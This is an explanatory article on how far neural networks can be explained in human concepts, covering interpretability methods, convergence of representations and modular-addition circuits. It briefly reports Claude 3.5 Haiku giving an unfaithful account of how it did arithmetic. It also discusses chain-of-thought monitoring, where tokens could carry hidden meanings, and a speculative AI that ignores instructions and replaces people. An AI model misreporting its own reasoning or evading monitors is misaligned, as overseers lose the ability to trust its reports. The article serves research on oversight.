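# Limits of human-interpretable explanations of neural networks

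## What does it mean to explain a neural network in human terms?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers that govern those steps come from training on examples, not from a programmer. Neural networks now translate languages, write software and prove theorems, and nobody can say in much detail how they do most of it. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Most of its methods produce something a person can read: a word attached to an internal part, a written train of thought, or an answer with steps a person can check. Such explanations can cover only what human concepts can express, and researchers disagree about how much that is.

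### From input to output

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which has little in common with a biological neuron. In a common design, a neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results and a constant. It outputs the total if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the incoming numbers are 2 and 3, the weights are 2 and −1, and the constant is 1. The total is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2, so the neuron passes 2 to the next neurons. If the incoming numbers are 1 and 5 instead, the total is −2, so the neuron outputs zero. This output is called the neuron's activation. The term is also used for whole lists of such numbers, anywhere between the network's input and output.

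Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the input as numbers, which represent the brightness of pixels or tokens (short pieces of text), and each later layer works on what the earlier ones produced. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, each token has a list of numbers that the layers update. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this list as a shared channel. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in, so at any depth the list equals the starting list plus everything the layers have added so far. Some components move information between tokens' lists, while others transform the contents of a single list. After the last layer, the network converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to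 the text and runs the network again.

Training sets the weights, which start out random and produce useless outputs. An algorithm measures how far each output is from the desired one, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Developers choose the examples, the measure of error and the layout of the layers, but no one specifies what a given activation should stand for.

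Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, recounts the usual story of how concepts emerge in a network that sorts pictures of cats, dogs and cows. In this story, early layers respond to colours and textures, middle layers to eyes, ears and fur, and the last layers to whole animals. Nobody built the concept "ear" into the network or included it in the training labels. Räz, a philosopher, argues that the story needs checking and describes a difficulty in doing so. A person might look through the pictures that most strongly activate a neuron and conclude that it responds to planes, but the same pictures could also fit a neuron that responds to shiny tubes with horizontal bars.

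A representation is a pattern of activation that reliably tracks something and that the network uses in its later computation. A pattern that appears whenever ears are in view but has no effect on later computation is not a representation. An ontology is the set of concepts in which a person or a system represents the world. A trained network has some ontology, but it doesn't come with a translation into human concepts. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that this is a strange position for a science. Researchers can read and change every weight and activation exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, but they still lack the higher-level theory they need to understand the system.

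### Three routes to an explanation

The most direct approach, mechanistic interpretability, is to take the network apart. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides this work into two phases, first finding a minimal set of parts responsible for some behaviour and then giving each part an explanation that a person can follow. The parts may be single neurons. But networks seem to store more things than they have neurons, by letting the patterns overlap, and many neurons respond to several things with no obvious connection. So researchers now often look for features instead. A feature is a candidate unit of representation, usually a direction in the space of activations, or in practice a fixed mixture of many neurons.

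With language models, people can also read what the model writes on its way to an answer, which is called its chain of thought. "Visible thoughts" is an older and broader term for reasoning kept readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect this text to be useful. Within a single run of a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and it can return to the early layers only through a written token. Reasoning that takes enough consecutive steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

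Amplification aims to help a person judge answers that are too hard to judge unaided, without examining the inside of the network. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. One person cannot survey everything relevant to the choice, but can ask AI assistants to estimate building costs, forecast passenger numbers and find the groups of users each design would serve badly. The person can have the assistants split these questions further, then weigh the answers. In debate, a related scheme, two AI systems argue against each other. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the debaters as reducing a difficult question to disagreements that a judge with limited computing power can resolve.

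These approaches look very different, but they share the assumption that the concepts in the network's ontology can be translated into concepts that people have or can acquire. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers rely on this assumption in the labelling phase. Experiments and arithmetic can show that a part of the network matters even if nobody knows what it represents, but labelling that part requires a human concept. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as guided by the belief that a human-understandable description of the mechanism exists.

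A reader still has to interpret a model's visible thoughts, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. Their argument from working memory shows that some of the information a model uses is in the text, but not that anyone can understand it, since a model could in principle use the tokens with meanings quite different from their usual ones. They thought this unlikely for the systems of 2025, because training on human writing leaves a model with a strong tendency to use words as people do.

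Amplification needs the assumption twice, once when the person chooses the subquestions and again when the answers come back. If a network judges a transit plan by a pattern that nobody has a concept for, nobody will think to ask about it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives this worry some support, arguing that an AI's advantage over people may lie less in computation than in having learned facts about the world that people have not. Which tasks can usefully be split is still an open question, according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). Christiano and colleagues also note that a network trained on answers produced in this way may solve the task in a totally different way from the person's decomposition. The steps would then justify the answer without making the network any less opaque.

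Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the assumption into set notation, with C_M for the concepts the machine uses and C_H for those the human interpreter understands. Concepts in C_M but outside C_H have no ready translation. A person could learn some of them with effort and good teaching, but the rest, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, are effectively untranslatable. The strong form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of such a system, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi restrict the principle to intelligences within some class of "explanatory complexity", which they leave for others to define. They also say that the field depends on the weak form being true, but they offer no argument that it is. According to the LessWrong essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*,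 if translation failed severely, interpretability would amount to weak correlations that do not carry over to new situations, and better tools would not fix it.

### Four ways an explanation can fall short

People use the word "uninterpretable" for several different problems, some of which can be solved. A network might, for example, use recordings of ship engines to predict which engines will break down within a month.

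A neural network might represent a familiar concept in an unfamiliar way. Suppose a network represents whether an engine is cold, but no single neuron does. Neuron 12 may read 5 or 50, and neuron 40 varies just as widely, but neuron 12 minus neuron 40 is always 2 when the engine is cold and 0 when it is warm. An investigator who examines the neurons one by one will not find the concept and may conclude that the network's concepts are alien. Better decoding, in this case a single subtraction, is enough to find it.

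The concept may also be new to people but one they can learn. Suppose one feature responds to a faint engine stutter that occurs when a particular kind of bearing wear is combined with a particular grade of fuel. Mechanics have no word for the stutter because nobody has listened for it, but a good mechanic can learn to hear it in an afternoon from a hundred recordings, some with the stutter and some without. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing whether a person has learned a concept by seeing if they can predict how it applies to new examples. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, would also want a new word for the stutter, on the grounds that reusing the closest existing word encourages people to forget the difference.

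A concept that no person could grasp would fail that test no matter how well it was taught. Suppose the prediction is based on a quantity that combines four thousand frequencies, where the effect of each depends on the levels of all the others, and no shorter description is close to accurate. The mechanic could calculate it with a printout and several weeks, but could never hear it, anticipate it or reason with it. A researcher can't tell for certain whether a concept is like this or whether nobody has yet found a way to teach it, so a long run of failed lessons is evidence, but not proof, that the concept is out of reach.

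A model can also be hard to understand because it has too many parts, even when each part is clear. Suppose the prediction is the sum of three million small rules, such as adding a little if the pitch drops after a cold start or subtracting a little if the hum stays steady at low speed. A mechanic can understand each rule, but reading them all at ten seconds each would take about four years of full-time work, and the mechanic still could not say why this particular engine got a warning. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a general trade-off in which the entire model and its training data might count as a complete explanation but would be incomprehensible, while anything short enough to follow can be only approximately correct. Hewitt and colleagues cite a precedent from biology, where scientists have mapped the complete wiring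 of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map has not been enough to understand the worm.

Whether a concept is ungraspable or just has too many clear parts to follow depends on what counts as a part. It seems more sensible to count only parts that mean something about engines than to count every arithmetic step. The quantity built from four thousand frequencies is a long list of multiplications, each of them clear. If those multiplications counted as parts, only their number would make the quantity hard to understand, and every neural network would already be transparent by the same standard.

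### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can also be plausible, meaning that it makes sense to the person who reads it, without being faithful, meaning that it matches what caused the output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports an example from the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two computations in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the total and the other working out the last digit, which together gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the way it had added. Anthropic suggests this happened because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do sums in its activations without such a guide.

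Comparing outputs would not expose the mistake, since both methods give 95. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards for explanations. Behavioural faithfulness requires an explanation to yield the same outputs as the network, while explanatory faithfulness also requires its intermediate steps to match the network's activations layer by layer. Only explanatory faithfulness rules out the explanation about carrying the 1. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often show that their explanations are understandable but pay less attention to whether they match the mechanism, which rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

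The usual way to test whether an explanation is faithful is an intervention, which means changing an activation, letting the rest of the computation run as normal, and observing the output. For example, a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A natural explanation is that it first identifies Texas and then the capital of Texas, but it might equally have memorised the whole answer. Researchers at Anthropic replaced features that seemed to represent Texas with the corresponding ones for California, and the output changed to "Sacramento". If the model had memorised the answer and the Texas features were only a by-product, the output should have remained "Austin".

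This kind of experiment helps test whether a pattern is a representation, for which Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions. The pattern must carry information about the property in question, and removing that information must damage the network's performance. It must also be possible to make the pattern misrepresent, by copying it in from another input so that the network treats the present input as having a property it lacks. The swap from Texas to California meets this last condition.

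Interventions seldom give a clean result. Researchers typically test whether a behaviour gets worse when they remove the parts they suspect, and whether it persists when they keep only those parts and replace everything else with activations from a different input. A small set of parts rarely passes both tests. According to Barez and colleagues, such a set usually explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Networks also contain redundant pathways, so if the output doesn't change when a part is removed, that does not prove the part was inactive.

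A successful intervention also does not establish which label for a part of the network is correct. Switching off Räz's neuron might impair the recognition of aircraft hangars whether the right label is "plane" or "shiny tube with horizontal bars". Researchers can distinguish the two by testing pictures that fit only one label, such as a polished pipe behind a railing, but they must first think of the less obvious label.

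## Why expect networks to share our concepts, and why doubt it?

Anyone who labels a part of a network assumes that a suitable human concept exists. The two main reasons to expect one are that networks and people learn about the same world, which may make the same concepts useful to both, and that language models learn mostly from human writing. But networks differ from people in their construction, inputs and tasks, and some researchers expect them to divide up the world in ways that nobody would recognise.

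### Concepts from a shared world

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed, the world makes certain concepts useful to almost any system that has to predict it. A chair contains an enormous number of atoms, but a person can predict where it will slide after a push by treating it as one solid object. A network that has to make the same prediction has the same reason to use the concept of an object. Wentworth writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that if the hypothesis holds, most human concepts translate faithfully into the concepts a powerful AI uses, and the translations are not very long.

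Early research on circuits suggested the same thing. A circuit is a group of connected neurons that together perform a recognisable step. "Universality" is the claim that different networks independently learn the same features and circuits. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger gives an example from the interpretability team Olah then led at OpenAI. The team found that many image networks recognise dogs by detecting left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combining the results.

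*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) lists similar findings. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the first layers of one image network to the last layers of another through a simple adapter. The combined network still performed well, even when the two originals had learned from different sets of photographs. Another group found "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. But Lenc and Vedaldi could exchange early layers more easily than later ones. Early layers mostly detect things like edges and textures, so the networks matched best in the layers with the least resemblance to human concepts.

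### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues go further and propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, regardless of their training objective or whether they learn from pictures or text. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In their version, pictures and sentences are different shadows of the same events.

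This is hard to test because two networks' activations have different lengths and no common units. Huh and colleagues therefore compare neighbours. Suppose they have 1,024 captioned photographs, including one of a lighthouse. A vision model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the researchers note the ten photographs whose lists are closest to the lighthouse's. They then give only the captions to a language model and note the ten captions whose lists are closest to that of the lighthouse caption. If three of those captions belong to photographs in the first group, the lighthouse's score is 0.3. The average over all the items is the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.01 for unrelated networks.

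Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a range of tasks had more similar representations than the weak ones did. Better language models also had representations more like those of vision models, although the similarity score reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether noise or major differences keep the score from being higher.

Researchers have suggested three reasons why networks might converge on similar representations. Training a network on more tasks leaves fewer representations that are good enough for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Training also seems to favour simple solutions.

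Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised world. In this world, each event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either. The networks learn which observations tend to occur close together, and the best solution is to give two observations a and b the similarity

log [P(a near b) / P(a)] + a constant.

Suppose umbrellas are in view 5 per cent of the time overall, but 40 per cent of the time near a wet street, which is 8 times the overall rate. Since each picture has exactly one caption, the ratio for the captions is also 8. A network that learns from pictures therefore ends up with the same similarities as one that learns from text.

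Real pictures and captions do not match one to one. Huh and colleagues doubt that language can convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two networks can agree only to the extent that their sources contain the same information. They also point out that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, so existing networks may be more human-like than networks have to be.

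### Concepts from human writing

The argument for shared concepts is more direct for language models. Someone who writes about a broken promise uses the concept of a promise to choose the words, so a model that represents promises can predict those words better. A commenter on Wentworth's essay extends this argument to human values. A system that predicts people well would probably represent what they want, although it would not have to pursue the same things.

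In *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that models may have concepts people lack, though they still expect training on human text to produce a large overlap with human concepts. But a model must also compute intermediate steps between the words it reads and the words it predicts, and they see no reason why every useful step should match a human concept. Later training can also weaken the influence of human text. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents began with human language and were then rewarded only for success at a shared task. The agents' messages drifted away from ordinary usage but remained useful to them.

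### The case for alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky took the opposing view in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In item 33, which is more an assertion than an argument, he wrote that an AI's thinking "is utterly alien on a staggering scale". His example was GPT-3, an early large language model. He thought its contents very likely would not translate well into human thinking, even if people could see what lay behind its numbers.

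Wentworth thinks this claim accounts for most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky, and considers what would follow from an extreme version of it, in which no human concept translates faithfully into the AI's ontology, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system. The AI could not reliably follow instructions, because nothing in it would correspond to what the words mean. An AI with the goal of keeping humans around would keep whatever fitted its own concept of "human", and might replace people with something that used fewer resources. Wentworth would consider a 99 per cent probability of doom reasonable in such a world. He thinks there is about a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about concepts. He says that the extreme version is oversimplified, and that the more realistic worry is a translation that exists but is so long that developers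 would need great precision to build it in.

Language models use human knowledge well, which would be hard to explain if they shared none of our concepts. Another commenter on the essay points out that an AI with none of our concepts could not learn about electrons from our books and would have to develop science from scratch. The more plausible dispute is over which concepts networks share with us.

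Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth is much more specific than item 33. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, because electrons are part of the world that both AIs and people have to predict. He expects more divergence in concepts about possible actions, and the most in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works. One example is "easy to understand", since whether a proof is easy depends on the reader as well as the proof. An AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort, and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky concedes that this concept may be general enough to have a counterpart in an AI, but he regards human values and corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction) as heavily reflective.

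An AI could also learn reflective concepts by studying those who use them. As one commenter notes, a person could in principle learn what an extraterrestrial species finds easy to understand without thinking as it does. Language models are trained on plenty of relevant text, since people often write about what they find easy, painful or fair. However, a model could represent "easy for people" without using that concept to manage its own computation. An investigator who found the concept in the model's activations might then mistake the model's knowledge about people for a description of how the model itself works.

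### Would stronger networks be easier to understand?

According to Hubinger, who stresses that this is his own interpretation, Olah expected interpretability to fall, rise and fall again as networks improve. The simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. Stronger networks can form clearer concepts, and Olah had found the image network InceptionV1 more interpretable than the weaker AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue until about human level, after which the concepts would remain crisp but become alien.

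The comparison of image networks supports only the rise, and the final fall is an extrapolation. It is also hard to say when a network has reached human level, because a network may exceed people at one task but not another. Pierucci and colleagues recount that in September 2026 a system of about ten thousand OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and produced a version of the proof that a computer could check. A correct proof doesn't show whether the models used familiar concepts to find it, so it neither supports nor refutes Olah's conjecture. Researchers test the conjecture more directly when they search superhuman systems, such as the chess program AlphaZero, for concepts that human experts lack.

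Hubinger doubts that the final fall in interpretability is inevitable. He thinks it may appear only because the conjecture assumes an unaided human overseer, and that with AI assistants, interpretability might keep rising or level off. That would depend on whether the assistants could convey the alien concepts to a person, or at least check them for that person.

### How much do networks agree?

Since 2024, several groups have re-examined the evidence for convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can look more alike just because they are larger. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one network with those in another. When there are many activations per item and few items, even unrelated networks get a positive score. Depth adds to the problem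 because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two ten-layer networks require 100 comparisons and two forty-layer networks require 1,600, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their photographs, and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles show how high a score can get by chance. They took the level that only about 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed as the new zero and rescaled the rest:

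corrected score = (observed score − chance threshold) / (1 − chance threshold).

An observed score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. Scores below the threshold become zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. As language models became more capable, they increasingly matched vision models in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

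Their correction may also remove real agreement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the chance level of CKA differs between layers, so the best match and the highest chance level may come from different pairs of layers. Suppose the best match scores 0.5 in a pair with a chance level of 0.1, but another pair has a chance level of 0.4. The correction uses roughly the higher chance level, so it gives about 0.17 instead of 0.44. In one family of language models, the correction changed the size trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared layers fixed in advance, in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend kept its original direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

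*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis? Structure over Geometry* (2026) describes another possible answer, that networks agree on how items are related, both nearby and across the whole collection, but not on the distances between them. The evidence for wider agreement comes from trees that connect all the items by the shortest possible set of links. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links that two networks shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree comparison adds little to the local evidence.

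The local evidence has its own weakness because it comes from a small number of items. Among 1,024 photographs, the nearest neighbour of a car may just be the only other vehicle. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour for a car might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

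Finding the same ten neighbours among 15 million items is a much stricter test than finding them among 1,024, and Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in agreement to this. When Koepke and colleagues set the neighbourhood at 1 per cent of the collection instead, agreement stayed stable. However, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the ten-neighbour test in the larger collections. The test's difficulty alone therefore does not explain why agreement between vision and language models almost disappeared.

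Koepke and colleagues also tested whether short captions explained the low agreement between vision and language models, by writing longer captions for another set of images. Agreement improved with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, still well below the agreement between two vision models. It was 83 to 92 per cent as high on CKA, which mainly reflects broad categories, but only 51 to 58 per cent as high on a measure of how the models rank all the distances. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

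### Why agreement between networks is not enough

Even perfect agreement between two networks would not show that people can understand either of them. Suppose two networks learn from the same recordings of ship engines, and both rely on the same quantity, which combines four thousand frequencies. They might place every recording among the same neighbours and get a perfect similarity score of 1, but a mechanic would be no closer to understanding the quantity. The score measures whether the networks group the recordings in the same way, not what the recordings in each group have in common. Pierucci and colleagues therefore separate the question of whether networks share a representation from the question of whether people can understand it.

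To learn whether networks share human concepts, researchers have to compare networks with people. Huh and colleagues do this for colour. They estimated how similar colours are to one another, first from how often the colours occur together in images and then from language models, and both sets of similarities resembled those in human colour perception. They also cite experiments in which networks' measures of image similarity largely matched people's judgments. These results are encouraging, but they concern perception, where the natural abstraction hypothesis is most plausible and Yudkowsky expects less divergence.

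Comparisons between vision and language models provide indirect evidence. People write captions, so if a vision model groups photographs the way a language model groups their captions, the vision model probably has some categories that people would recognise. Koepke and colleagues found only coarse agreement, which supports this conclusion for broad categories but not for finer distinctions.

Agreement between networks does not by itself show that they represent reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks share some structure but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. It objects that the "statistical model of reality" in Huh and colleagues' account is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge on it.

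### Looking for concepts without names

Pierucci and colleagues try to define precisely what alien concepts would be. Much like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, they divide the distinctions that a model represents and uses into those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts and the rest, which they call xeno-representations. But it is unclear whether xeno-representations include concepts that people could learn, such as the unnamed engine stutter.

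They also argue that a network's internal state has more possible properties than there are descriptions. A property divides the possible states into those that have it and those that do not. Ten on-or-off neurons have 2^10, or 1,024, possible states. Each state can have a property or lack it, so there are 2^1,024 possible properties, a number with more than 300 digits. If activations vary continuously, the number of states is infinite. Cantor's theorem then implies that there are more properties than finite descriptions, so some properties have no finite description.

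This argument does not show which distinctions a trained model uses, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the properties are arbitrary divisions with no role in the computation. The same argument applies to the position of a pendulum, which has infinitely many indescribable properties but is still easy to understand. A real network can use only distinctions that its weights and arithmetic can compute, and those weights are a finite description, so no real network uses the indescribable properties. The practical question is whether the distinctions a network uses have descriptions short enough for a person to follow.

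Their argument about research methods is more persuasive. Several methods can find only what the researcher already has a concept for. To train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a chosen property from activations, a researcher needs labelled examples of that property, such as true and false sentences. Network Dissection, a method for image networks, compares neurons with a fixed list of objects, textures and colours. Another method starts from a written description of a personality trait. Even when a method needs no labels at the start, researchers often judge it by whether they can label what it finds.

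Pierucci and colleagues compare the situation to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found alien life in such a large universe. Interpretability researchers keep finding familiar concepts, but this may be because they mostly look for familiar ones. These findings show that networks contain many human concepts, but not how much of a network those concepts account for. Nearest-neighbour scores need no labels, so they avoid this bias but can't show whether people understand what networks share.

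Pierucci and colleagues propose starting from the network instead, and treating the location of a representation as a separate question from its meaning. Researchers have located a representation when they can specify where it is, reproduce its pattern of activation and change it with consistent effects. They should also test random changes of similar size, to check that the effects don't simply come from disrupting the network. They can then refer to the representation by its coordinates, much as astronomers can catalogue an object before they know what it is. This could help with safety tests, which usually look for behaviour that people can already name, such as deception or power-seeking. If an action depended on a distinction that nobody had named, researchers might still detect it through its effects.

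A representation located in this way would be a candidate xeno-representation if its structure stayed stable but attempts to label it gave weak or inconsistent results. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "Violated expectation" roughly fits all three, but the model might be tracking something more exact. All their examples are hypothetical, and they do not report finding a xeno-representation in a real model. A real candidate could turn out to have an ordinary meaning that nobody had thought of yet.

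## Which unfamiliar concepts have been found, and could people learn them?

Researchers have found several networks that solve problems in ways nobody taught them and few people would have guessed. One small network adds numbers by rotating them around circles. The chess program AlphaZero makes plans that world champions miss, and image classifiers rely on patterns too faint for people to see. These are among the best-studied candidates for unfamiliar concepts, and some are much easier to understand than others.

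### Addition by rotation

Modular arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 12, 10 + 3 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add with a modulus of 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorised these but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. It must have found a general method, even though it received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 5 comes after 4.

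Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method from its weights and activations. The network gives each number a position on a circle. With a modulus of 7, the numbers could be a seventh of a turn apart, or about 51 degrees, which puts 3 at 154 degrees and 5 at 257. These angles add up to 411 degrees, a full turn plus 51, which is the position of 1. The network uses several circles with different spacings. On a circle with a frequency of 3, each number is three-sevenths of a turn from the next, so consecutive numbers are far apart, but the angles for 3 and 5 still add up to the position of 1.

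The network does not store the angles themselves. It stores their sines and cosines and combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

On the circle with a frequency of 1, the number 3 has a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of 0.43, and the number 5 has −0.22 and −0.97. The identity gives 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62, which is the cosine of 51 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer c by adding up one wave for each frequency k. For inputs a and b and a modulus of 7, the score is

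score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7).

Every wave reaches its peak of 1 at the correct answer. For 3 + 5, with frequencies 1 and 3, the scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Total | −0.28 | 2 | −0.28 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −1.12 | 0.40 |

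A single wave would also give the right answer the highest score, but the score would be 1, against 0.62 for the closest wrong answer. Adding the second wave makes the scores 2 and 0.40, because the wrong answers that score high on one wave score low on the other. Extra waves matter more with a modulus of 113, where a single wave with a frequency of 1 would give 0.998 to an answer that is off by one. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it weighted them equally, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer that is off by one would score about −2.

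The evidence for this explanation is unusually strong. The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance, but removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's also reduced the error on unseen sums. The remaining 5 per cent therefore looks more like noise than a second, hidden method.

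Nobody adds this way, but anyone who has followed the example can understand the method. It is a familiar concept in an unfamiliar form, the mildest of the four kinds of shortfall. Each neuron's activity seems to rise and fall across the table of sums for no reason, but a Fourier transform, the standard tool for splitting a signal into waves, reveals the pattern. It helped that mathematicians had developed Fourier analysis long before and that the task was simple enough for a complete check.

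### Clocks and pizzas

Even for this task, networks do not all learn the same method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add with a modulus of 59. Some rotated numbers as Nanda's network did, a method Zhong and colleagues named the clock. Others used a method nobody had described before, the pizza.

A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two inputs. With a modulus of 7, the pairs that add up to 1 are 0 and 1, 2 and 6, 3 and 5, and 4 with itself. Their midpoints all lie on the same line through the centre of the circle. Every other answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer from which line the midpoint is on. The regions nearest to each line look like slices of a pizza.

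The two methods give the same answers but with different confidence. For a single frequency k, the pizza score is the clock score multiplied by an extra factor:

|cos(πk(a − b)/7)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7).

With a frequency of 1, the clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for every pair. The pizza gives it 1 for 4 + 4, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and only 0.22 for 2 + 6. The numbers 2 and 6 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is near the centre, where all the lines meet. Zhong and colleagues could tell the methods apart by checking whether a network's confidence depended on the difference between its inputs. In one network, when they kept only one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula only 75 per cent. The network used several pizzas at once, which made up for the weak spots. Its accuracy was 33 per cent with one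 circle and 91 per cent with three.

The method a network learns depends on its design. The clock method requires multiplying numbers that come from the two inputs. A transformer's attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, makes this easy. When Zhong and colleagues weakened that mechanism, networks learned the pizza method instead. Both kinds of network can add perfectly, so testing only their answers would not reveal the difference.

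Many networks used neither method. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent for networks with two to four layers. The threshold for a circle was strict, so these figures may exclude some networks whose arrangements were nearly circular. Still, researchers could fully explain only a minority of very small networks on a task as simple as clock arithmetic. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues made only a preliminary study of them and left further analysis for later, so the unexplained networks may still be understandable.

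The clock and the pizza may also be less different than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which two remainders can be enough to identify a number. For example, 23 is the only number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 and 2 when divided by 7. In one of Zhong's pizza networks, a group of neurons with a frequency of 15 favours answers that are about 59/15, or 3.9, apart. Other groups favour answers with other spacings, and the correct answer is the only one that every group favours. The same holds for clock networks.

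Whether these networks learned one concept or two therefore depends on how much detail a description keeps. The shared description explains why both kinds of network succeed, but not why a pizza circle gives no clear answer for 2 + 6. At least some of this structure also appears outside transformers that work with number symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar waves and trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to add with pictures instead of numbers.

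### Addition in language models

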